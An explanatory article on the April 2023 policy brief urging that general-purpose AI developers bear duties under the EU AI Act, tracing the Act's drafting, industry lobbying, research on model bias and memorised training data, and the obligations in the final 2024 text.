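# The April 2023 policy brief on general-purpose AI and the EU AI Act

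## How the draft AI Act treated general-purpose AI before April 2023

On 13 April 2023, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and several other organisations published *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, a policy brief on the European Union's draft AI Act. The brief is better known by the title of the AI Now Institute's announcement, *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*. In it, Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna, Amba Kak and colleagues asked lawmakers to place legal duties on the companies that build general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning AI that people can put to many uses and build into many other products. They asked for those duties to start at data collection instead of falling entirely on the firms that later apply the technology.

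The April 2023 brief came out while the AI Act was still going through the EU's legislative procedure. The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, each adopt a position on the proposal, and the three institutions then negotiate the final text in meetings called trilogues. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the brief, and the Council had adopted its position, known as the general approach, on 6 December 2022. Parliament was still working on its position when the brief came out.

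### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The European Commission wanted the law to intervene in proportion to risk. According to the *Explanatory Memorandum* published with its proposal, heavy duties would apply only to AI systems likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights. The proposal sorted systems by their use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and classed as high-risk other uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and border control. For chatbots and deepfakes, it required little more than telling people that they were dealing with AI. It imposed no new duties on most other software.

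A company that sold a high-risk system had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before the sale, it also had to put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against those requirements. For most of the listed uses, the company could carry out the assessment itself.

Most of this work fell to the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark, whether for payment or free. The bank or employer that used the system was the "user", which the final Act calls the *deployer*. Users had lighter duties, chiefly to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. The proposal had no separate term for a *downstream provider*, a firm that builds its own product on a model that someone else trained. Such a firm was legally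 the provider of the product it sold.

Whether the draft Act treated a system as high-risk depended on its *intended purpose*, defined as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a paper from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, gives two examples of image-recognition systems with an intended purpose: one looks for signs of skin cancer and the other for potholes. A large language model, which can draft a poem or screen a job application, has no comparable purpose. If its developer named no high-risk use, the high-risk requirements did not apply to the model, however its customers used it.

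The Commission knew this and at first saw no problem. In *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, Camille Schyns quotes minutes of Council meetings that record the Commission's view that the law did not need a definition of GPAI "as only high-risk use is regulated". The nearest thing to a duty on model developers was Recital 60 in the preamble, which stated that suppliers of software tools and pre-trained models "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers and users. Recitals guide how a law is interpreted but create no obligations on their own. *EU AI Act* (2022), a position paper from the code-sharing platform GitHub, quotes the passage with approval.

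Under Article 28, a distributor, importer, user or other third party took on all the provider's obligations if it sold a high-risk system under its own name, changed the system's intended purpose, or substantially modified it. In the last two cases, the original provider no longer counted as a provider.

Suppose a software firm trains a language model further on past hiring decisions and sells the result under its own name as a tool for ranking applicants. Under the draft Act, the firm has put a high-risk system on the market, so it must document the data, test the accuracy and answer to the authorities. The company that trained the underlying model has no obligations to the firm under the draft. The April 2023 brief took Article 28 to confirm this, since the article implied that developers of general-purpose AI would become responsible only if they significantly modified or adapted a system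 for high-risk use. The article was less clear than this reading suggests, because its clauses on changed purpose and modification dealt with systems that were already high-risk. They did not address the usual case with general-purpose AI, in which someone adapts a system outside the high-risk list for a use on that list.

In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute, drawing on work by ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, argued that the draft Act would leave small European firms to make other companies' models comply with the law, which might be technically impossible for them. It also warned that a flaw in one model could spread to every product built on it. For example, anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could appear in chatbots, news articles and teaching materials. The institute wanted the law to treat both the original developer and the firm adapting the model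 as providers.

### The Council's general approach

The member states went from exempting GPAI to regulating it within about a year. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency (member states chair the Council in six-month turns) wrote the exemption into the text. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the key phrase, that GPAI systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". In May 2022 the French presidency replaced the exempting article with draft Articles 4a to 4c. The accompanying recital in the Council of the EU's compromise text (2022) cited "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain", the line of companies between the first developer and the final user. Minutes that Schyns obtained show that some governments welcomed the change and others wanted GPAI to stay outside the regulation.

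The Czech presidency reworked the articles in autumn 2022. National ambassadors approved the result unanimously on 18 November, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it in December. The text appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022).

Article 3(1b) defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider means to carry out "generally applicable functions", for example translating, answering questions, detecting patterns, recognising speech or images, and generating video or audio. Such a system "may be used in a plurality of contexts" and may form part of many other systems. The definition covered far more than chatbots and expressly included open-source software. It depended on what the provider intended, although the Future of Life Institute had proposed basing it on what the system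 was able to do.

Article 4a required GPAI systems to comply only with Article 4b, apart from the bans, the transparency rules, and the provisions on test environments and voluntary codes. Its second paragraph applied the Article 4b duties even if the developer supplied only a pre-trained model that the customer would still fine-tune, that is, train further for a particular task.

In Article 4b, the Council imposed duties on GPAI developers but left open how heavy these would be. Any GPAI system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have to meet the high-risk requirements. They would apply to GPAI only once the Commission had adopted implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission issues under a law and that a committee of member states votes on. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law entered into force to write them. The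 acts were to "specify and adapt" the requirements in light of technical feasibility, the value chain and the market, after a consultation and an impact assessment.

Other parts of the article were more definite. Once the implementing acts applied, developers would have to assess their own systems, without an outside body. The Future of Life Institute had wanted an independent assessment. Developers would also have to monitor systems after release and keep technical documentation for ten years. The article did not require them to have the quality management system that the Act required of ordinary high-risk providers, which included written procedures for collecting and filtering data. Paragraph 5 required developers to give downstream providers the information they needed to comply, subject to trade secret protections, and its wording did not delay that duty until the implementing acts applied.

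Paragraph 6 addressed the difficulty in the 2021 proposal by treating every mention of a system's intended purpose in the high-risk rules as a reference to its *possible* use as a high-risk system. A GPAI developer could therefore no longer avoid the rules simply by not naming a purpose.

Article 4c also exempted a provider from all of Article 4b, including the duty to inform downstream firms, if the provider had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or other information supplied with the system. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it was invalid if the provider had sufficient reasons to think that someone might misuse the system. A provider that detected or heard of misuse on the market had to take all necessary and proportionate measures to stop it, considering the scale of the misuse and the seriousness of the risks. This exemption was one of the brief's main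 targets.

It is hard to tell how many developers would have qualified for the exemption, because the article never became law in this form. A company with thousands of business customers might have struggled to show that it had no reason to expect a recruiter or a bank among them. But the text did not define "sufficient reasons" or oblige the company to look for misuse.

The Council also replaced Article 28 with a new Article 23a, which closed the gap in the earlier draft. Anyone who marketed a GPAI system as a high-risk system, or as part of one, became the provider of a new high-risk system. Unlike Article 28, the new article did not release the original developer, so both companies would have duties for the same product unless the developer had used Article 4c.

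### The case against duties on developers

On 27 September 2022, ten industry associations led by the software trade association BSA (2022) urged the EU institutions to reject the GPAI proposals. They endorsed the Commission's stated goal of limiting the law to the minimum necessary requirements, but argued that the new articles would overturn it. They said that GPAI is mostly used for low-risk purposes, and that the Act would now place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations" on it because of what a minority of customers might do. Their statement, quoted in Tech Monitor, called this "a fundamental departure from the original structure of the AI Act". On this view, risk comes from how GPAI is used, so the company that chooses the use should be responsible for it.

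The more technical objection was that developers cannot foresee how a general-purpose tool will be used. Microsoft argued in an open letter to the Czech presidency, quoted by Schyns, that without knowing a tool's purpose "there is no way of being able to comply" with the high-risk requirements. The 2021 text partly supports this. It required an "appropriate level of accuracy" in the light of the intended purpose, and an error rate harmless in a tool for drafting advertisements may be unacceptable in one that sorts asylum claims. Replacing "intended purpose" with "possible use" brought developers into scope without telling them which use to test for. The objection is much weaker against duties that do not depend on a use, such as documenting the training data. The Future of Life Institute had also conceded that nobody can foresee every use. It asked developers to assess reasonably foreseeable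 misuse, a standard that product safety law already applied.

In October 2022 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, set out a separate worry for open-source developers. Researchers commonly post trained models online for others to adapt, with no plan to sell anything. Under Article 4a(2), sharing a model that still needed fine-tuning could make the person who shared it subject to the law. GitHub asked the Council to delete that paragraph and the mention of open source in the definition, and to place the obligations on whoever put an open-source system into service. The general approach kept both the paragraph and the mention. It exempted research and development activity, and a volunteer could have excluded high-risk uses under Article 4c, but neither provision gave the clear assurance that GitHub wanted.

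After the Council adopted its position, the German digital industry association Bitkom rejected separate GPAI rules in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022). It asked instead for cooperation along the value chain, so that the final provider could get what it needed to comply. Bitkom also objected to the implementing acts because it thought a question so important to companies should not be left to the EU's administration.

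Bitkom nonetheless proposed amendments in case the articles survived. Each requirement would go to the party best placed to control the risk, and the companies could settle the allocation by contract. A developer could permit a particular customer's high-risk use if that customer agreed in writing to take over the obligations, and the developer would then have to supply the essential information. Bitkom also wanted developers to lose the Article 4c exclusion only if they were *promoting* their systems for high-risk uses. That request suggests that companies expected the Council's stricter condition to bind them. Relying on contracts has a weakness, because a small firm that licenses a model from one of a few very large suppliers has little bargaining power and will usually sign the supplier's terms.

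### What Corporate Europe Observatory documented

Corporate Europe Observatory, which describes itself as a "research and campaign group" and works against corporate influence on EU policy, published its report in February 2023. The report's language is partisan, but much of its evidence consists of documents the group obtained through freedom of information requests. In these documents, Google told the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers". In a July 2022 paper, Google argued that GPAI systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that the rules on data governance and transparency would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice. Microsoft wrote in its open letter that it saw no need for a section on GPAI. In September 2022, the US government sent the Czech presidency an informal paper with similar objections.

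Some of the pressure came through intermediaries. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told the group that large technology companies had asked small firms in his network to sign the BSA letter, and that the alliance had advised them not to. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors included Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, did sign. It said its sponsors had no vote on its positions.

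Schyns also counted 1,012 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had recorded with lobbyists by mid-January 2023. Google had the most, with 28, followed by the consumer group BEUC with 18. Microsoft had 14. Industry and trade associations accounted for 56 per cent of the meetings. These figures cover AI in general, and most members can choose whether to report their meetings.

The report's larger claim is that the lobbying "appears to have had the desired effect", because the Council postponed the GPAI rules. The documents show what the companies asked for, but not why the governments decided as they did, and Schyns grants that the Council's secrecy makes this hard to establish. The outcome only partly fits the claim, since Google and Microsoft wanted GPAI left out and the Council kept it in, though with a delay and an exception that suited the companies.

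Parliament was at least as divided. The Greens and the Left had proposed amendments to classify any system of undetermined use as high-risk. The liberal Renew group wanted original developers to be subject only to the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the conservative ECR group wanted to keep GPAI as such out of the regulation. By the time the brief appeared, press reports suggested that Parliament was considering obligations specific to the original developers.

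## What the brief argued and how well its reasoning holds

### Authors and signatories

Eight people wrote *Five considerations*. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West worked at the AI Now Institute, Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru at DAIR, Maximilian Gahntz at the Mozilla Foundation, Irene Solaiman at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, and Mehtab Khan at Yale's Information Society Project. Zeerak Talat was an independent researcher. Myers West said discussion of the brief began before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Hendrix 2023, *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*).

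The brief lists 63 people, including its eight authors, and nine institutions, for a total of 72 signatories, but published counts differ. The AI Now Institute announced "over 50" and the Mozilla Foundation 57, both excluding the authors, while a summary on the website Ken on Threats gave more than 75.

Some of these people had recently disagreed in public over the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March that called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru and her co-authors criticized the letter in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from what people and companies do with automated systems. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, defended the letter in Reuters' *AI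 experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was sensible to consider unlikely but devastating events.

Abeba Birhane and Meredith Whittaker, who study and criticise present harms, signed the brief. So did Markus Anderljung and David Krueger, who work on catastrophic risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Nicolas Miailhe, Olle Häggström and Raja Chatila signed both the pause letter and the brief. People focused on present harms and people focused on catastrophic risks could agree on the text partly because it asks for scrutiny of developers without ranking the dangers. Its examples are all present harms, but someone worried about future systems would also want developers to be accountable for how they build them.

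### What the authors asked for

The authors wanted the Act to cover any model that someone could adapt to different high-risk uses, and in the brief they endorsed the Council's definition as a good starting point. They feared that lawmakers preoccupied with ChatGPT would write rules for text and image generators alone. Such rules would miss face recognition, speech recognition and translation. They would also miss more mundane products that cloud companies already sold, such as statistical models that a hospital could adapt to predict health risks or a welfare office to allocate benefits. In her interview with Hendrix, Myers West gave the example of Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service.

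A wide definition should age better than one written around chatbots, but it makes the rest of the argument harder. The harms the brief describes, such as hate speech and leaked personal data, come mostly from generative models. A translation tool or a benefits model has different faults. Duties for such a broad category would have to vary with the kind of model, and the brief does not specify how.

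The authors wanted those duties to cover the whole product cycle, from collecting, cleaning and annotating data to building, testing and applying the model. Their main reason was that a developer can examine the training data and find out what it failed to test, while a downstream firm usually cannot. They added that many developers are large companies that can easily afford such checks, that these companies profit from products they take no responsibility for, and that customers often still depend on the developer's cloud services after launch. If the law bound only the last firm in the chain, developers would have good reason to sell unbranded models and leave compliance to the buyer.

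Khan told Hendrix that if lawmakers were worried, for example, about a model that imitates musicians who aren't paid for it, they would look at where the developer got its data and on what licensing terms. A firm that builds an app on the finished model may not know these things. Myers West acknowledged that this arrangement could give everyone involved a kind of plausible deniability.

The brief's strongest point is about access. A duty to share information, like the one in the Council's text, would only partly answer it, because a developer cannot share records or test results it never made, and a customer who learns of a fault in the training data still cannot retrain the model.

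The authors also objected to Article 4c, the Council's exemption for developers who rule out high-risk uses in their instructions. They compared it to privacy notices, which rarely tell people how their data is used. The comparison is loose because a privacy notice addresses consumers, while an Article 4c exclusion would address businesses, which are more likely to read the terms and can sometimes choose another supplier. Their better argument was that flaws in the data exist before anyone chooses a use. A developer can therefore look for them without knowing the use, and they remain in the model whatever the instructions rule out. The brief still holds downstream firms accountable for the context in which they apply a model.

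On testing, the authors warned against reducing the law to "a superficial checkbox exercise". They noted that a face-recognition system can score well on a standard test set and do much worse on racial and gender minorities. Researchers had agreed on hardly any tests for language models. The authors therefore wanted regulators to treat documentation, such as model cards (short standard descriptions of a model and its test results), as one step in a broader evaluation. They also wanted regulators to consult civil society and researchers outside industry on the methods.

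This advice was sensible in April 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with the demand for "rigorous diligence, validation, and scrutiny" before release. A regulator that wants to stop a release needs a standard that the model has failed, and the authors said that no stable one existed. They also conceded that it is difficult to ensure GPAI works for every possible use, because its tasks are so general. Microsoft had made a similar point to the Czech presidency when arguing against the rules. The authors concluded instead that developers should test more widely, but they did not say how much testing would be enough.

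In the Mozilla Foundation's press statement, Kak went further than the brief she had co-written. She wanted the Act to set "the precedent for regulating general purpose AI models as 'high risk'". The brief calls for due diligence, but not for that label and the duties attached to it. Khan seemed less committed to the label. In NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*, she objected that sorting AI into high and low risk misses its "dynamism".

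### Whether only developers can reduce the harms

The brief's account of inherent risk is its most contestable part. The authors wrote that GPAI models can produce hate speech, entrench narrow worldviews and reproduce private information, and that these harms will occur however downstream firms adapt the model. They concluded that the harms "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself". An effective downstream remedy for any one of these harms would refute that claim for that harm. A weaker claim would be that only the developer can inspect or reduce some of these faults.

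The brief links to a study of bias that illustrates the difference. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3 complete the sentence "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted a completion as violent if it contained a listed term such as "shooting" or "bomb", and 66 did. Prompts naming other religious groups produced far fewer violent completions. In a separate analogy test, GPT-3 paired "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23 per cent of the time.

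The same researchers then reduced the bias without changing the model, by putting a short positive phrase such as "Muslims are hard-working" in front of the prompt. Across 50 adjectives, the share of violent completions fell from 66 to 46 per cent, and with the six best adjectives it fell to 20 per cent. For Christians, with no such phrase, it was 13 to 15 per cent. A customer could therefore remove much of the measured bias, but the added phrase also affected the subject of the stories, which tended to be about money after "Muslims are luxurious". Abid and colleagues doubted that this was a general solution. Their result is evidence against the strong claim but is consistent with the weaker one.

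Developers did not find a lasting fix either. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the test on InstructGPT, a later model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to avoid biased and toxic output. They found few violent continuations and only a weak bias, but the rate of violent continuations rose several-fold when they replaced the religion's name with common first names associated with it. In ChatGPT, a still later model, the bias was many times stronger with either kind of prompt. Work on the model had helped, but not with the indirect form of the bias, and some of the gain disappeared as OpenAI continued development.

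#### Bias after fine-tuning

The best evidence against the strong claim was already available when the brief came out. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether stereotypes in a pre-trained model carry over into products fine-tuned from it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, into two classifiers. One predicted a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed, using more than 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations. The other flagged toxic comments, using almost 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages.

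For occupations, the researchers measured bias by dividing how often the classifier correctly recognised, say, surgeons whose biographies had used "she" by how often it recognised surgeons whose biographies had used "he". They then altered the model before fine-tuning. In some runs they applied an algorithm that strips bias from the model's internal representation of words, in others they added random noise, and in others they skipped pre-training.

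The finished occupation classifier hardly changed, however much of the bias-removal algorithm the researchers applied. It still recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female ones. Even without pre-training, the pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with that of the ordinary model. The fine-tuning data explained far more of the bias. A 10 per cent rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5 per cent rise in the ratio, while a large cut in the base model's bias went with a change of only 0.5 per cent. If a recruitment firm had built this tool, reducing the bias in RoBERTa would have done little to help its female applicants.

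Yet the recruitment firm could not easily have fixed the problem either. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data, the bias stayed almost the same. In the toxicity classifier, deleting every comment that mentioned a group reduced bias only if the model had not been pre-trained. The pre-trained version still labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because pre-training had exposed it to how people use the word on the web. Steed and colleagues cautioned that their results might not hold beyond classification, and the brief was mostly concerned with models that generate text or images.

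Later studies support both sides. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, agreed with Steed's group. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, supports the other side. They studied models adapted through written instructions, or prompts, which is cheaper than fine-tuning and very common. Bias before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or more for gender, in a task about whom a pronoun refers to. In question answering, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. None of the prompt-based remedies they tried worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. The two results are compatible because fine-tuning changes the model and prompting does not, so a firm that only writes prompts inherits more of the developer's bias and has fewer ways to remove it.

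*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compared Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on example answers. Fine-tuning raised the share of biased responses from 17.8 to 35.8 per cent. Biases that survived a rewording of the question were more likely to match the model's preferences before fine-tuning, and those that did not were more likely to be new. These results make responsibility harder to divide than the brief's two layers suggest, because developers do much of their own fine-tuning before release, and a bias introduced at that stage may still come from the developer.

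#### Memorised training data

The case for acting on the model is much stronger for memorised data. Here the brief links to *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise from a random image step by step. The researchers took the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, and generated 500 pictures from the caption of each. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, they suspected a memorised image and compared it with the original. They found 109 near-copies, most of them photographs of recognisable people. They also tried the 1,000 most-duplicated images on Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released, and recovered 23.

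These rates are low, given that the researchers chose images that were likely to leak. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the method also relied on outside help, such as knowing the captions. Repetition in the training data mattered a great deal, since most of the images recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates. But Imagen also reproduced three of 500 unusual images that appeared only once. The brief mentions medical documents, but Nasr and colleagues raised medical data only as a warning about future models.

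The remedy in this case lies mainly with the developer. Removing duplicates before training reduces memorisation, according to *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the field, and nobody downstream can do that. For language models, *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) lists duplication, model size and length of training as the main causes, all of which the developer controls. The same paper tests ways to suppress memorised text by adjusting a model's internal signals as it runs, but customers who rent a model over the internet do not usually have the access this requires. They can filter the output, but without the training data it is hard to know what to filter for.

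Research since 2025 has mostly been about books, because of the copyright lawsuits against AI companies. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most had not memorised most of the books, but some had memorised particular books extensively. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered long passages from four commercial models despite their safeguards.

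*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports the finding closest to the brief's claim that harms would persist however downstream firms retooled a model. After fine-tuning, leading models reproduced substantial verbatim portions of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. The models had already memorised the text, and fine-tuning brought it out, which is very nearly what the brief described. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes work from 2024 that had already used fine-tuning to extract memorised training data. Here too, the remedy lies largely with whoever trains the original model. These results probably overstate the risk to personal data, which was the brief's concern, because a well-known book may appear in the training data many times and a private address only once.

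### The objection from two signatories

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, signed the brief. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), published eleven months later, appears to contradict it. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email to lure someone to a malicious website. The email may be ordinary, and the model drafts it without any information about the website. A developer could prevent this misuse only by making the model refuse to write emails. Email scanners and lists of blocked sites work better against phishing.

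The essay is mainly about misuse, which the brief hardly discusses. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their argument applies "less strongly" to bias, and they made an exception for memorised copyrighted material, which is a problem however it is used. They also thought that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. They could therefore sign the brief and write the essay without contradiction, provided they did not take the sentence about harms that "can only be addressed" in the model literally. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. That criticism applies equally to the brief's strongest sentence.

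The brief's argument works without that sentence. Duties at every stage are justified if each company can do something the others cannot. A developer can remove duplicates from the training data once, and every product built on the model benefits. A recruitment firm can check its own hiring data and the results for its own applicants, which the developer never sees. The brief comes close to this position when it objects to making downstream firms *wholly* liable for choices that only the developer made.

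The weaker claim supports requiring developers to document their data, reduce memorisation, test for known biases and pass on the results. But it gives less support to Kak's proposal to treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, because many of the high-risk requirements depend on how the model will be used, which the developer may not know.

### Open-source models

The authors did not say how any of this should apply to open-source models, although GitHub had raised the question six months earlier and Solaiman's employer hosts such models. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023), published the next day, noted the omission. Elsewhere, in *Large-scale AI models*, the AI Now Institute complained of "slippery definitions" of open source and said that large technology firms still largely control the biggest models.

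That may be true of the biggest models, but the Council's definition, which the authors endorsed, also covered small models that a university group might post online for free. Two of the brief's main reasons are weaker for these small models. The group does not have a large company's resources, and if it publishes its training data along with the model, a downstream firm can inspect that data. But many developers release a model for download and keep the data private, and then the argument about access applies almost unchanged.

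## What the final Act adopted and how far the brief influenced it

### Parliament's rewrite in spring 2023

Parliament's negotiators had been drafting duties for GPAI developers for at least a month when the brief came out. The MEPs in charge of the Act, co-rapporteurs Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, presented a first text on 14 March 2023. According to a Euractiv report summarised by Meyer (2023) in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*, developers would have to submit to outside audits of a system's performance, predictability and safety, find and reduce biases in their training data, and document the risks they could not remove.

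Lobbyists responded quickly, and MEPs recorded 67 meetings on AI in March 2023, the most of any month in the 2023 data in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. According to Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023), it was clear by 13 April, the day the brief was published, that the law would include models like those behind ChatGPT, but not how it would do so.

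A fuller draft, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), dates from 14 April. It marks changes from a previous version and already contains a long Article 28b on "foundational models". It would have required developers to check the identity of their business customers and randomly sample how those customers used the model. Parliament later dropped the customer checks.

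Reuters described what followed as eleven days of rapid drafting, from 17 to 27 April. In February, Tudorache had told the agency that the Act would not cover generative AI in depth. Coulter and Mukherjee report in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* that on 17 April he and Benifei proposed that developers disclose any copyrighted material in their training data. The negotiators accepted this but rejected conservative MEP Axel Voss's proposal to make developers ask rights holders for permission. The change was less sudden than this account suggests, since the draft of 14 April already included a copyright clause and the March text had included most of the other duties.

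Also on 17 April, twelve MEPs working on the Act published an open letter (European Parliament, 2023). They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the Act and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene a summit on very powerful AI. Parliament's political groups reached a deal ten days later, two committees approved it on 11 May, and the full Parliament adopted it on 14 June.

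### Article 28b

Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington, described what Article 28b would require of developers. Before releasing a foundation model, they would have to show that they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would have to examine their data sources for suitability and bias, reach appropriate levels of performance and cybersecurity, write instructions for downstream firms and register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted data they had used.

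These duties did not depend on how customers used the model, so a developer could not avoid them by ruling out high-risk uses. Parliament also wrote the duties into the law, whereas the Council had left the details to the Commission.

But Article 28b covered fewer products than the brief wanted. It did not apply to Parliament's wider category of "general purpose AI system", which is defined in Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*. The April draft expressly left out "simple multi-purpose AI systems". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, complained that the result was much narrower than Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose systems. Parliament also declined to label foundation models high-risk. Svenja Hahn, a liberal MEP who helped negotiate the text, told Reuters that this made the compromise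 "innovation-friendly".

### The compromise of late 2023

Industry and several governments opposed Article 28b during the trilogues. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained position papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states. In September 2023 Google wanted rules only for high-risk uses of the most capable foundation models. Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's but asked negotiators to delete the references to independent experts. Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions.

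The French government, which had hopes for the new Paris company Mistral AI, also thought the duties were too strict. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed regulating applications and exempting foundation models, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future*. The law would then not have regulated the models' developers, the outcome the brief had warned against. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue.

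On 28 November the Council presidency, then held by Spain, offered member states a compromise in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). It assured them that the text contained "only very limited obligations". All developers of GPAI models would still have to evaluate and document their models, inform downstream firms, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would have further duties. A model would fall into this group if its training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

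The presidency also kept part of the Council's 2022 approach, in a rule that the final Act does not include. A company selling a finished GPAI system that customers could use directly for a high-risk purpose would have had to name such uses in its instructions and meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements.

Eight days later, negotiators had a revised text, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*. Only developers of models with systemic risk would now have to carry out evaluations. Possibly in exchange, the draft lowered the computing threshold tenfold to 10²⁵ operations, which brought more models into the stricter group. It also added an exemption for open-source models. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December after a 36-hour session (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI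 Act*). Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council followed on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August.

### The duties in the adopted Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives every developer of a GPAI model four main duties in Article 53:

- to keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
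- to give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties do not apply to open-source models. For a model to qualify, its developer must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. The developer does not have to publish the training data, so a firm that downloads the model may have little information about that data beyond the public summary.

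Article 51 applies stricter rules to models with systemic risk. A model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the number of business users remains one of the criteria for doing so.

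Developers in this group cannot use the open-source exemption. Article 55 requires them to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it fail or cause harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Developers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

### How the Act compares with the brief

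The Act meets the brief's central demand that developers have legal duties of their own. Developers must document, among other things, where their training data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and any methods they used to detect bias. These rules cover much of the development stage, but they are weaker than Parliament's proposal, which would have allowed developers to use only datasets subject to appropriate checks for suitability and bias. Under Article 53, a developer that finds bias in its data must document its detection methods but does not have to remove the bias.

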